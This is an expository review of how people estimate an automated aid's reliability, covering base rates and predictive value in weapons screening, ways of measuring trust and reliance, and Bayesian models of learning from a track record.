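# How people estimate an automated aid's reliability from experience and description

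## What an aid's reliability is and how a person can come to know it

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a classification or an alarm and leaves the final decision to them. At some airports, software draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that may show explosives, and a screener decides whether the bag needs a closer look. Air traffic controllers have software that warns them of possible conflicts between aircraft. A chatbot is also an automated aid when someone asks it a question, reads its argument and then decides on an answer. All these systems make mistakes, so before deciding, users have to judge how often the aid is right.

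An aid's actual reliability is the share of cases in which it is right, in the setting where a person uses it. Perceived reliability is the person's estimate of that share. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the operator's judgement of the probability that the automation is correct. Any reasoned decision to accept the aid's advice or override it (decide against it) depends partly on this estimate. Someone who overestimates the aid's reliability will follow errors she could have caught, while someone who underestimates it will discard good advice or spend time checking it.

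### One aid, several figures

Suppose an aid screens 1,000 bags, 50 of which contain a weapon. It sounds an alarm for 45 of those 50 and misses 5. It clears 855 of the 950 harmless bags and wrongly sounds an alarm for the other 95.

| | Weapon | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| "Clear" | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

People use the word "reliability" for several percentages in this table. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right (45 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 90%). The hit rate is the share of weapons that set off the alarm (45 of 50, also 90%), and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that do (95 of 950, or 10%). Calculating either rate requires knowing what is in the bags, but a screener at work has only the aid's verdict. She needs its predictive value, the probability that the aid is right given that verdict, which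 is 32% for an alarm (45 of 140) and 99.4% for a "clear" (855 of 860).

One user of this aid may say it is right 90% of the time and another may say about a third. Both can be correct, because the first is thinking of all the bags and the second only of the alarms. An experimenter who compares both answers with the aid's accuracy across all bags will mark the second user wrong, even though that user has learned how often the alarms are right.

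The low value of an alarm comes from the base rate, the share of bags that contain a weapon at all. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. The three quantities are then:

- accuracy = hb + (1 − f)(1 − b)
- probability that an alarm is right = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]
- probability that a "clear" is right = (1 − f)(1 − b) / [(1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − h)b]

The second and third lines are applications of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. If the machine stays the same and only the base rate changes, the results are these:

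| Bags with a weapon | Accuracy | Alarms that are right | "Clears" that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 90% | 79% | 95% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy stays the same because this aid does equally well on bags with and without weapons. A useless aid can also have high accuracy. One that never sounded an alarm would classify 950 of the 1,000 bags correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but would find no weapons.

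Laboratory studies often use a fairly high base rate because they need enough targets to analyse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, put a forbidden item in 30% of the images. The "90% reliable" version of the aid matches that row of the table, with 27 of every 34 "Danger" verdicts and 63 of every 66 "Safe" verdicts right. The gap between these figures widens when targets are rarer. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, imagine an airport officer whose aid catches 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless luggage. If 1% of the luggage holds a threat, only 16% of the alarms are right.

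Equipment in use shows the same gap. According to The Independent's *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, a 30-day police trial in 2024 produced 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans. False alarms made up only 4.29% of scans, but just 12 of the 130 alarms, about 9%, were correct. That figure counts every knife as a correct find, although the police would not say whether the knives were illegal.

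In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives detectors. The screeners complied with alarms less often as the alarms' predictive value fell. When the false alarm rate was 20% and the predictive value was 0.3, close to that of the worked example, they ignored about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to see.

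Which figure a user receives also matters. Du and colleagues had 60 students steer simulated drones while a detector checked the drones' photographs for people. All the students received true figures for the same detector, but one group learned its overall accuracy, another its predictive values, and another its hit rate and correct rejection rate. In the less accurate of two versions, silence was right 92% of the time, so there was seldom reason to check. Students who knew the predictive values left a silent detector unchecked in 84% of cases, compared with 47% for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38% for those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. No group was told the base rate, so students in the last group had to guess it before they could work out how likely silence was to be right. The kind of figure made no reliable difference to how students treated alarms.

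A machine's hit rate and false alarm rate can change with its settings. Schools that use weapon detectors report repeated alarms for spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles. A safety consultant told Education Week (2026) that schools can reduce these false alarms by lowering the sensitivity, at the risk of missing guns and knives. The same scanner can therefore differ in actual reliability between two schools, and both schools can report their figures correctly.

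### The estimate, the attitude and the act

Perceived reliability is a belief about how often the aid is right. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to rely on the aid, and perceived reliability is only one of its sources. Strickland and colleagues list others, including the user's personality and expertise, the workload, the risk attached to the decision, and how humanlike the system seems. Dependence is the behavior of accepting the aid's verdict, following it, or handing cases over to it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction between attitude and behavior, but they call dependence "reliance." They point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it.

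A user can believe that an aid is reliable and still have good reason to override it. For example, a screener may think that the aid is right about 90% of bags and that she is right about 95%. When the two disagree, she overrides the aid because she is more confident in her own judgment. Her estimate of the aid's reliability may be exactly right, but a supervisor who saw only the overrides might conclude that she had a low opinion of it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of decision support in industrial work, lists confidence, task difficulty and the demands of the situation alongside perceived reliability as influences on dependence.

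In several experiments, people's ratings or estimates of an aid did not match how they used it. In the drone study, the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, but their willingness to leave a silent detector unchecked differed by a factor of two. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between estimate and behavior. Students discussed two-choice reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In one experiment, nobody told the students which answers were correct. After four conversations, they adopted the assistant's answer to a fifth question 90% of the time if it had been right on all four, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong on all four.

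The students' opinions of the assistant differed more than their decisions did. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often it had been wrong, they gave the always-right assistant an average of 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. So the students had noticed some difference, but it did not affect their decisions. The gap is modest for such different assistants, and Jones and colleagues allow that students may have based the rating partly on how often they had gone along with the assistant. Still, a researcher with only the behavioral data would have concluded that the students saw no difference.

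### Experience and description

A person can estimate an aid's reliability by watching it work. Experienced accuracy is the share of correct outputs among the cases the user has seen and could check. Checking is the harder condition to meet because it requires outcome feedback, which tells the user after a case whether the aid was right. Few jobs provide feedback as complete as that in the experiments that Strickland and colleagues analyse, where students classified ships with an aid's advice. After each ship, the screen showed the correct class, the student's choice and the aid's advice, and the student then estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

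Users may learn little about an aid's reliability from experience without feedback. Jones and colleagues tested this in a further experiment by randomly assigning students to see or not see the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student had given, with 95% confidence on average. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave in to an assistant that had always been right before, and 21% gave in to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

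Feedback can also be partial, which distorts a person's estimate of the aid's reliability. If the screener in the 1,000-bag example opens only the bags that set off the alarm, she learns the truth about 140 bags and not about the other 860. The accuracy she experiences is 32%, even if she remembers and calculates correctly. She doesn't find out that the aid was right to clear 855 bags, and she learns of its 5 misses only if somebody later uses one of the weapons. The New York subway count is incomplete in the same way, since it includes the false alarms but not the number of weapons that passed the scanners undetected.

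Real threats are so rare that airport screeners would get almost no feedback on their performance from them alone (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). Many airports therefore project stored images of weapons and bombs onto the X-rays of passengers' bags, and the screener learns whether she caught the fictional threat. This feedback is mainly about her own detection, and it bears on the aid's reliability only if the aid has also processed the projected image.

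Even a full record of an aid's past performance may not reflect its current reliability. Strickland and colleagues note that changing weather, sensor noise or a cyberattack can alter an aid's reliability. A run of errors may be the user's only sign of the change.

A person can also learn an aid's reliability from a description. A manufacturer, employer or experimenter gives the user an accuracy figure, so she has an estimate before the aid has handled any cases. Description can also supply information that experience leaves out, such as the rate of misses. It requires a figure that is credible and applies to the user's own situation.

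In November 2024, the US consumer-protection agency, the FTC, took action against Evolv, the maker of the scanners in the New York trial. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The proposed settlement forbids the company to misrepresent its products' accuracy or false alarm rates. Schools had bought the scanners under multi-year contracts, and a buyer without her own test data has little evidence for checking a maker's claims.

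An accurately reported figure may still not apply to the user's situation. It may come from a place with a different base rate, or from before someone changed the settings. One school in the FTC's complaint raised its scanner's sensitivity after the machine reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing, and the change brought "a 50% false alarm rate". Any figure from before the change was out of date. The new figure is also ambiguous, because it could mean that half of all harmless students set off the alarm or that half of all alarms were false, which are very different situations.

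Many users have both kinds of evidence. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, told professional screeners that a simulated explosives detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, then gave them 66 practice images with feedback after each. The detector resembled the equipment at real airports. In the main test, where bombs were far more common than at any checkpoint, it classified 91% of the images correctly, but only 48 of its 80 alarms were correct. A screener who remembered "7% false alarms" and then saw two in five alarms turn out false might well have decided that she had been misinformed, though both figures were correct.

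## Ratings, numeric estimates and behavior as measures of perceived reliability

Researchers infer a user's estimate of an aid's reliability from a rating, a numeric estimate or the user's behavior. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) collected all three from 240 people who checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures with a simulated AI assistant.

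| Measure | Wording | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "I can rely on the system" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
| Numeric estimate | "How likely do you think AI is to answer correctly on the next trial?" | 0 to 100 |
| Behavior | "Do you want to answer this yourself, or let the AI answer for you?" | Self or AI |

Only the numeric estimate can be compared directly with the assistant's actual accuracy. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, a user who estimates 80% has overestimated its accuracy by 20 percentage points. A rating on the five-point scale has no correct answer, and a decision to let the AI answer is compatible with many different estimates.

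### Ratings

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had 120 people drive a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a system that warned of obstacles. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted the system and how far they could "count on" it, from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Completely"). Other researchers use questionnaires with many items. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) adapted one that has separate sections on perceived reliability and technical competence, leaving out its questions about personal attachment to the system.

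A high rating suggests that the user thinks the aid is usually right, but it doesn't show how often. Two people may both rate an aid 5 out of 7 when one believes it is right 75% of the time and the other believes it is right 95% of the time. Still, if people rate a 90% reliable aid above a 70% reliable one, they have probably noticed a difference in reliability.

Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the aid's record. A user may rate an aid higher because they like working with it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), trust ratings after 40 trials rose with both the aid's actual reliability and the user's general tendency to trust automation. Spillner and colleagues found that people who thought they knew little about the task's subject reported less trust in the aid but followed its advice about as often as everyone else.

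Two ratings of trust may not agree. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) compared people's average rating after each trial with their score on an established trust-in-automation scale. The correlation was only .21 in size, and the paper describes it as negative but prints a positive value. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), ratings during the task correlated .40 with a later questionnaire when the partner was a robot. When the partner was an AI, the correlation was −.11, which could easily be due to chance.

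### Numeric estimates

Sanchez's participants completed the sentence "I think the Collision Avoidance System was XX% reliable" on the same questionnaire as the ratings. In the experiments that Strickland and colleagues analyze, participants answered a question about the future after each ship: "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" A researcher can also ask for a count, such as the number of errors in the last 50 cases. An answer of 10 errors converts to an estimate of 80% reliability. The user doesn't have to calculate a percentage, but her answer depends on her memory of individual errors.

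A numeric estimate is easier to interpret than a rating, but it may refer to all cases or only to alarms, as in the baggage example. Sanchez's questionnaire did not specify which. The system was right in 95.4% of all events, but most participants gave a lower figure. For half the participants, nearly all the system's errors were false alarms. About one alarm in six was false, so 83% would have been a reasonable estimate for the alarms alone.

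People also have expectations before they use an aid. Before participants in Biswas and colleagues' study had seen the assistant do anything, their estimates of its reliability were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. This may partly reflect real differences in belief and partly a habit of choosing high answers on any scale.

### Scoring an estimate

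The signed error is the estimate minus the actual reliability, so a positive error means that the user overestimates the aid. The absolute error is the size of that difference without its sign. Here are four invented users, each with a different aid:

| User | Actual reliability | Estimate | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | +10 | 10 |
| B | 70% | 75% | +5 | 5 |
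| C | 80% | 75% | −5 | 5 |
| D | 90% | 80% | −10 | 10 |
| Mean | 75% | 75% | 0 | 7.5 |

The mean signed error is zero although every user is wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Researchers can use it to check whether a group leans toward optimism or pessimism, but they need the mean absolute error, here 7.5 points, to see how far a typical user is from the truth.

Neither score shows whether better aids get higher estimates. For that, researchers fit a straight line to the estimates and take its slope. With r for actual reliability, e for the estimate and bars for the means, the slope is:

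Σ(r − r̄)(e − ē) / Σ(r − r̄)²

For these users it is 150/500, or 0.3. An aid that is 10 points more reliable receives an estimate only 3 points higher.

Estimates can be responsive but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose four other people estimate the same aids at 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Their slope is 1, because each 10-point improvement in the aid raises the estimate by 10 points, but every estimate is 20 points too low. Four people who all answered 75% would have a mean signed error of zero and a slope of zero. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) therefore evaluates the two properties separately and calls responsiveness "sensitivity". A slope below 1 does not prove that people learned badly, since limited evidence and the ends of the scale can also flatten it.

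The researcher must also decide what counts as the true value. An aid programmed to be right 80% of the time may be right in only 6 of its first 10 cases. A user who then answers 60% is 20 points below the programmed rate but exactly matches the accuracy she experienced. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of correct answers at 3, 6 or 9 in each block of ten, depending on the task.

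### Behavior

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured how often people followed an algorithm that predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks in which the participant's final prediction matched the algorithm's. The switch fraction is the share of tasks with an initial disagreement in which the participant changed to the algorithm's prediction.

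Agreement is a poor guide to belief because people often agree with an aid by coincidence. Write m for the share of first answers that already match the aid's, and s for the switch fraction. If the user never abandons an answer that the aid supports, then:

agreement = m + (1 − m)s

A user whose initial answers match the aid's 80% of the time and who never switches has an agreement rate of 80%. So does a user whose initial answers match 50% of the time and who switches in 60% of disagreements (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). The first user may pay no attention to the aid. Raees and Papangelis also object that agreement does not show whether the person adopted the advice or already had the same opinion.

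An agreement rate can equal an aid's accuracy without being an estimate of it. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which university students would drop out, with an aid that was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%). Participants accepted 73% of its suggestions, although nobody had told them whether any suggestion was right. Those who gave a first answer were right 67% of the time with that answer, and they switched in only 35% of disagreements with the aid. Someone who knew both accuracies but could not tell which suggestions were wrong would have done best to accept all of them.

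The switch fraction excludes coincidental matches, but it uses fewer cases. If a user initially disagrees with the aid four times, a single switch changes the score by 25 percentage points. The measure also requires a first answer, which can alter the behavior under study. Spillner and colleagues found that people accepted more of the aid's wrong suggestions when they had to commit to an answer beforehand, whereas earlier experiments had suggested the opposite.

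Whether people hand a case over to the AI also depends on their self-confidence, as the screener's overrides did in the baggage example. Biswas and colleagues measured the effects of self-confidence and of people's estimates of the AI's accuracy, holding one constant while varying the other. A 10-point higher estimate raised the odds of handing over the case by about 21%, while 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

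A user's checking can show how reliable they think particular outputs are. In Sanchez's study, drivers could press a key to look outside for obstacles while they steered. Drivers whose system tended to give false alarms looked more often during alarms, while those whose system tended to miss obstacles looked more often when it was silent. Both groups checked in ways that suited their system's errors, but their estimates of overall reliability did not differ significantly. Each estimate was a single percentage, which could not record separate judgments about alarms and silence.

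Checking also depends on how much attention the main task requires and on the person. The average look outside lasted only 0.87 seconds, which Sanchez attributes to the constant demands of steering. Older adults checked alarms more often than younger adults but gave the system higher reliability estimates. People with farming experience also checked alarms more often than people without it, but their reliability estimates were no lower.

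Some researchers treat a quick response as a sign of confidence in the aid and a slow one as a sign of doubt. But response time also includes reading, thinking about the case and carrying out the procedure. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who had to give a first answer took 16.4 minutes on average to finish, and the others took 13.8. Because the first group had an extra step, their longer time isn't evidence that they had a lower opinion of the aid.

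As in the drone study, dependence sometimes changes while ratings stay the same. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify cities from photographs with an AI's help. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but the confidence score shown beside each suggestion averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People adopted the AI's advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time respectively, but their ratings of trust in its predictions did not differ significantly. They may have reacted to the individual scores without forming a different opinion of the system as a whole.

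Outside the laboratory, convenience and embarrassment also affect how much people rely on an aid. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students considered teaching staff more credible than AI systems but relied heavily on AI because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously, without social risk.

### When and how to ask

Asking for a single estimate at the end of a session is quick, but the answer may depend heavily on the most recent events. In Sanchez's study, the aid made the same number of errors for every driver, either spread over the hour or concentrated in one half. Older adults gave lower estimates when the errors came in the second half. The timing made no significant difference to younger adults' estimates.

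Asking people how they felt at an earlier stage is also risky, because what they have learned since could distort their memory. At the end of their experiment, Yin and colleagues had participants rate how much they had trusted the algorithm before and after learning its accuracy. Asking after every case avoids this problem and shows how an estimate develops. It also reminds people to monitor the aid's accuracy, which they might not otherwise do.

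The questions "How reliable was it?" and "Will it be right next time?" have the same answer only if the aid's reliability is stable. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of its first 100 cases and then in 10 of the next 20. Its record is 100 out of 120, or 83%, but a user who has noticed the decline might reasonably give it a 50% chance on the next case. In the experiments that Strickland and colleagues analyze, reliability shifted without warning in most conditions, so the question about the next case was the appropriate one. Researchers have to score the answer against the rate the experimenter set for that stage, not against the next outcome alone, because an aid with an 80% chance of being right will still sometimes be wrong.

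The starting position of a slider matters because leaving it there takes no effort. In those experiments, the slider started at 50 every time. The researchers excluded 20 of 260 students, either for leaving it there more than half the time or for long runs of 0, 50 or 100. Such rules catch inattentive people, but 50 was the correct answer for one group during one stage, when the aid was right half the time. A slider that starts at the previous answer instead makes "no change" the easiest response. Strickland and colleagues cite evidence that the sudden jumps in some earlier studies may have occurred because moving the slider took more effort than leaving it alone, and that beliefs may have changed gradually.

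Payment might make people take more care, depending on what it rewards. Yin and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct final prediction. The bonus had no significant effect on how often people followed the algorithm or how much they said they trusted it. But it rewarded good predictions about speed daters, not accurate estimates of the algorithm's reliability. To reward the estimate itself, an experimenter can deduct a penalty equal to the squared difference between the estimate p and the outcome, which is 1 if the aid is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a user who believes that the probability is q, the expected penalty is:

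q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on her answer, so she does best by reporting p = q, her actual belief. This assumes she wants to maximize her average pay and understands the rule, which is a lot to expect of someone in a short online experiment.

An estimate of 70% can also be firm or tentative. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked people before each task to imagine that the AI's next answer was correct, and to estimate its chance of getting the one after that right. They then asked the same about an incorrect answer. Someone who would move from 70% to 72% or 65% holds the belief more firmly than someone who would move to 90% or 40%. Many people found these questions hard or answered them carelessly. The researchers' strictest quality checks, which rejected patterns such as a higher estimate after an imagined error, left 3,430 changes of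 belief to analyze. Substituting default values for the rejected answers raised the number to 6,560.

### How far the measures agree

Experiments by Sanchez and by Spillner and colleagues, 20 years apart, both found a weak relationship between what people say about an aid and what they do with it.

| Study | Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez | Trust rating and numeric estimate | .54 |
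| Sanchez | Trust rating and checking | −.24 |
| Sanchez | Numeric estimate and checking | −.13 (not significant) |
| Spillner and colleagues | Trust rating and agreement rate | .25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | Trust rating and switch rate | .25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | Agreement rate and switch rate | .70 |

The negative signs are expected because people who trust an aid more should check it less. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Trust ratings and numeric estimates shared about 29%, so one cannot replace the other. Trust ratings and agreement shared about 6%. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found a weak link, in conversations with a chatbot, between trust in the chatbot's competence and a change of mind against expert opinion (standardized coefficient = .21).

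Correlations that pool several groups can mislead. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust and agreement with the AI correlated at .43 overall, but the correlations were negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35) within the three explanation conditions for which the paper gives separate figures. This can happen when the groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, even though the more trusting people within each group agree less. In Sanchez's data, too, drivers who trusted the system more checked it slightly more during alarms (a correlation of .20), probably because the drivers with false alarms, who had good cause to check them, also gave higher trust ratings than the drivers with misses.

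A numeric estimate predicts behavior better when the two are close together in time. Sanchez compared a single estimate, given at the end, with an hour of checking and found no significant relationship. Biswas and colleagues compared each estimate with the next decision and found a clear relationship.

Average ratings and average behavior can also move together even when individuals' ratings and behavior are only loosely related. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, both responded to the algorithm's accuracy in broadly similar ways. The size of the response can still differ between measures. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found that reliability affected trust about twice as much as it affected dependence. Short also cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which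 trust predicted dependence less well under a high workload. Two experiments could therefore reach different conclusions about how well people notice an aid's reliability only because one recorded ratings and the other behavior.

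## What an ideal learner would conclude from a track record

Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and a user who has watched it make two errors in 20 cases estimates its reliability at 86%. That is 9 points too low, but it is what the evidence supports if she knew nothing about the aid beforehand. To tell whether such an error comes from poor reasoning or an unrepresentative sample, researchers compare people with an ideal learner, an imaginary user who starts with some prior belief and revises it after each case according to the laws of probability.

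### Real and imagined cases

The standard ideal learner assumes that the aid has a single fixed reliability, θ, and that one error does not make another more or less likely. The probability of a particular sequence with s correct outputs in n cases is then θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The learner does not know θ, so she starts with a prior, a curve showing how plausible she finds each possible value. A convenient family of curves, the beta distributions, has the form θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, her belief after the n cases is proportional to the product of the two expressions:

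θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

This is another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. Its mean is the probability that the next output will be correct:

estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The prior has the same effect as having already seen *a* + *b* cases, of which *a* were correct and *b* were incorrect. If the learner considers every reliability from 0 to 100% equally plausible, the prior is flat and *a* and *b* are both 1. After 18 correct outputs in 20 cases, her estimate is 19/22, or about 86%. This is lower than the 90% she observed because one of the two imagined cases is an error.

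The curve also shows how uncertain she should be. After 18 correct out of 20, there is a 95% probability that the aid's reliability lies between about 70% and 97%. After 90 out of 100, the interval is 83% to 94%.

The usual textbook 95% interval works badly for such short records. It is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 × √[share × (1 − share)/n]. For 18 out of 20 this gives 77% to 103%, and for a perfect record it gives 100% to 100%, which would mean that 20 correct answers prove the aid never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the beta distribution performed well even with few questions, although the main simulation drew the true accuracies from the same flat prior that those intervals assume.

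Similar cases provide less information about an aid's reliability than the same number of varied ones. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of several test questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Similarly, a screener who sees an aid clear 20 nearly identical suitcases learns less about the aid than she would from 20 different ones.

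The rule can also be written as a step after each case. If the learner's real and imagined cases so far add up to N, then:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (N + 1)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Biswas and colleagues used this equation to calculate the strength of people's priors from their answers about an imagined next case. In the earlier example, the firm belief would move from 70% to 72% or 65%, so it is equivalent to 13 or 14 cases. The tentative belief would move to 90% or 40%, so it is equivalent to about one case.

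This equation gives errors and successes equal weight, but the size of each update depends on how far the outcome is from the current estimate. At an estimate of 90%, an error is 90 points away and a success only 10, so an error moves the estimate nine times as far. A large drop after an error therefore doesn't by itself show error overweighting, which means lowering an estimate by more than the error warrants. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, a study of reactions to good and bad news, shows why the benchmark is needed. Its simulated ideal updates were larger after bad news, while participants' actual updates were larger after good news, so even equal updates would have been biased.

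### A stated accuracy as imagined cases

A user can add an accuracy figure from a manufacturer or employer to the calculation as imagined cases. If she is told "90%" and gives the figure the weight of 10 cases, a = 9 and b = 1. If she gives it the weight of 1,000, a = 900 and b = 100. With the smaller weight, she expects the figure to be off by about 9 percentage points in either direction, and with the larger, by about 1.

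Suppose the aid is right in only 60% of the cases she then sees:

| Cases seen | Estimate if "90%" is worth 10 cases | Estimate if it is worth 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 89.7% |
| 50 | 65% | 88.6% |
| 100 | 62.7% | 87.3% |
| 1,000 | 60.3% | 75% |

Experience and the stated figure have equal influence when the learner has seen as many cases as she treats the figure as representing. To bring her estimate within 5 points of the observed 60%, she needs to see 50 cases if she treats the figure as equivalent to 10 cases, and 5,000 if she treats it as equivalent to 1,000. Few users will ever check 5,000 cases. Two people who hear the same claim and watch the same 100 cases can therefore reasonably end up 25 points apart, because they give the claim different weights.

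The weight should not equal the number of cases in the manufacturer's test, because the results of even a large test may not apply to the user's setting. The beta prior handles this doubt poorly because it does not allow for the possibility that the figure is irrelevant.

Suppose a user gives the 90% figure the weight of 1,000 cases but allows a 5% chance that it doesn't apply to her, in which case she would start from a flat prior. She then sees 12 correct outputs in 20. A 90% reliable aid would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 runs of 20, so the probability that the figure doesn't apply rises from 5% to about 86%. Her estimate of the aid's reliability falls to 63%, whereas without the initial doubt it would still be 89%. When a stated figure conflicts with a user's own experience, an ideal learner's estimate depends heavily on how much she doubted the figure at the start.

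### What a short record can hide

An aid that is 95% reliable has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no errors in 20 cases, a 38% chance of making one, and a 26% chance of making two or more. If many people use identical copies of this aid for 20 cases each, over a third will see a perfect record and about a quarter will see an accuracy of 90% or less, so their estimates of its reliability should differ even if they all reason perfectly.

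Rarer errors are even harder to learn about. A 99% reliable aid makes no errors in 50 cases about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). A user must check 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

A perfect record is also weak evidence for choosing between two good aids. The probability of twenty correct outputs in a row is 82% if the aid is 99% reliable and 36% if it is 95% reliable, so the run favors the better aid by only 2.3 to 1. The difference between the aids may matter in practice, because the 95% reliable aid makes five times as many errors.

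An ideal learner who starts from a flat prior and sees an aid succeed 20 times out of 20 would estimate its reliability at 21/22, or 95.5%, with an interval from 84% to almost 100%. A user who answers "100%" claims more than the evidence supports, although nothing she has seen contradicts her.

### When recent cases deserve more weight

The beta-binomial rule ignores the order of the cases, which is correct only if the aid's reliability is fixed. In the earlier example of an aid that is right in 90 of 100 cases and then in 10 of the next 20, a learner with a flat prior estimates 83%. After a longer good record, she would react more slowly. If the aid had been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and then in 25 of the next 50, she would still estimate 93%. Strickland and colleagues point out that this slowness would be dangerous after a cyberattack on a system that had long worked well.

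One remedy is to move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each outcome, however long the record. With a fraction of 10%, the latest case has a weight of 10%, a case ten places earlier 3.5%, and one fifty places earlier 0.05%. In the 120-case example, if the late errors were evenly spread, a learner using this rule would end with an estimate of about 55%, close to the aid's current performance.

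Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects*, show that such discounting of older cases comes close to the ideal when the world can change without notice. In their model, a probability usually stays the same from one case to the next, but now and then a new value replaces it, drawn from the same prior each time. The more often the probability changes, the faster old cases should lose their influence. Under these conditions, good reasoning produces a recency effect, in which the latest outcomes influence an estimate more than earlier ones.

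If the aid's reliability is in fact stable, discounting older cases makes the estimate less precise. When each new outcome gets 10% of the weight and the aid is 90% reliable, the estimate keeps fluctuating by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation) even after thousands of cases, so it is no more precise than a plain average of 19 cases.

A better learner changes the fraction by which she moves her estimate toward each new outcome. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) explain in their review, *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, that this fraction should shrink as evidence accumulates and jump when something has probably changed. In one model they describe, the fraction is ω + τ − ωτ, where ω is the probability that a change has just occurred and τ is the learner's remaining uncertainty as a share of the total uncertainty about the next outcome. If τ is 0.05 and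 ω is 0, she moves 5% of the way toward the new outcome. If ω is 0.5 instead, she moves 52.5% of the way.

The rarer an aid's errors have been, the more strongly a new error suggests that its reliability has changed. Suppose reliability has a 1% chance of changing before each case, and that after a change every value is equally likely. An error from an aid known to be 90% reliable raises the probability of a change to only 5%, and the ideal estimate of its reliability falls to 87%. An error from an aid known to be 99% reliable raises the probability of a change to 34%, and the ideal estimate falls to 77%. One correct output then brings that estimate back to about 92%, and a second to 96%. So even an ideal learner can react sharply to the first error of an excellent aid, but her estimate recovers quickly if no more errors follow.

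The exact calculation is demanding because the learner has to keep track of every point where a change might have happened. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) found that a small set of simple rules with different fixed fractions approximates it well.

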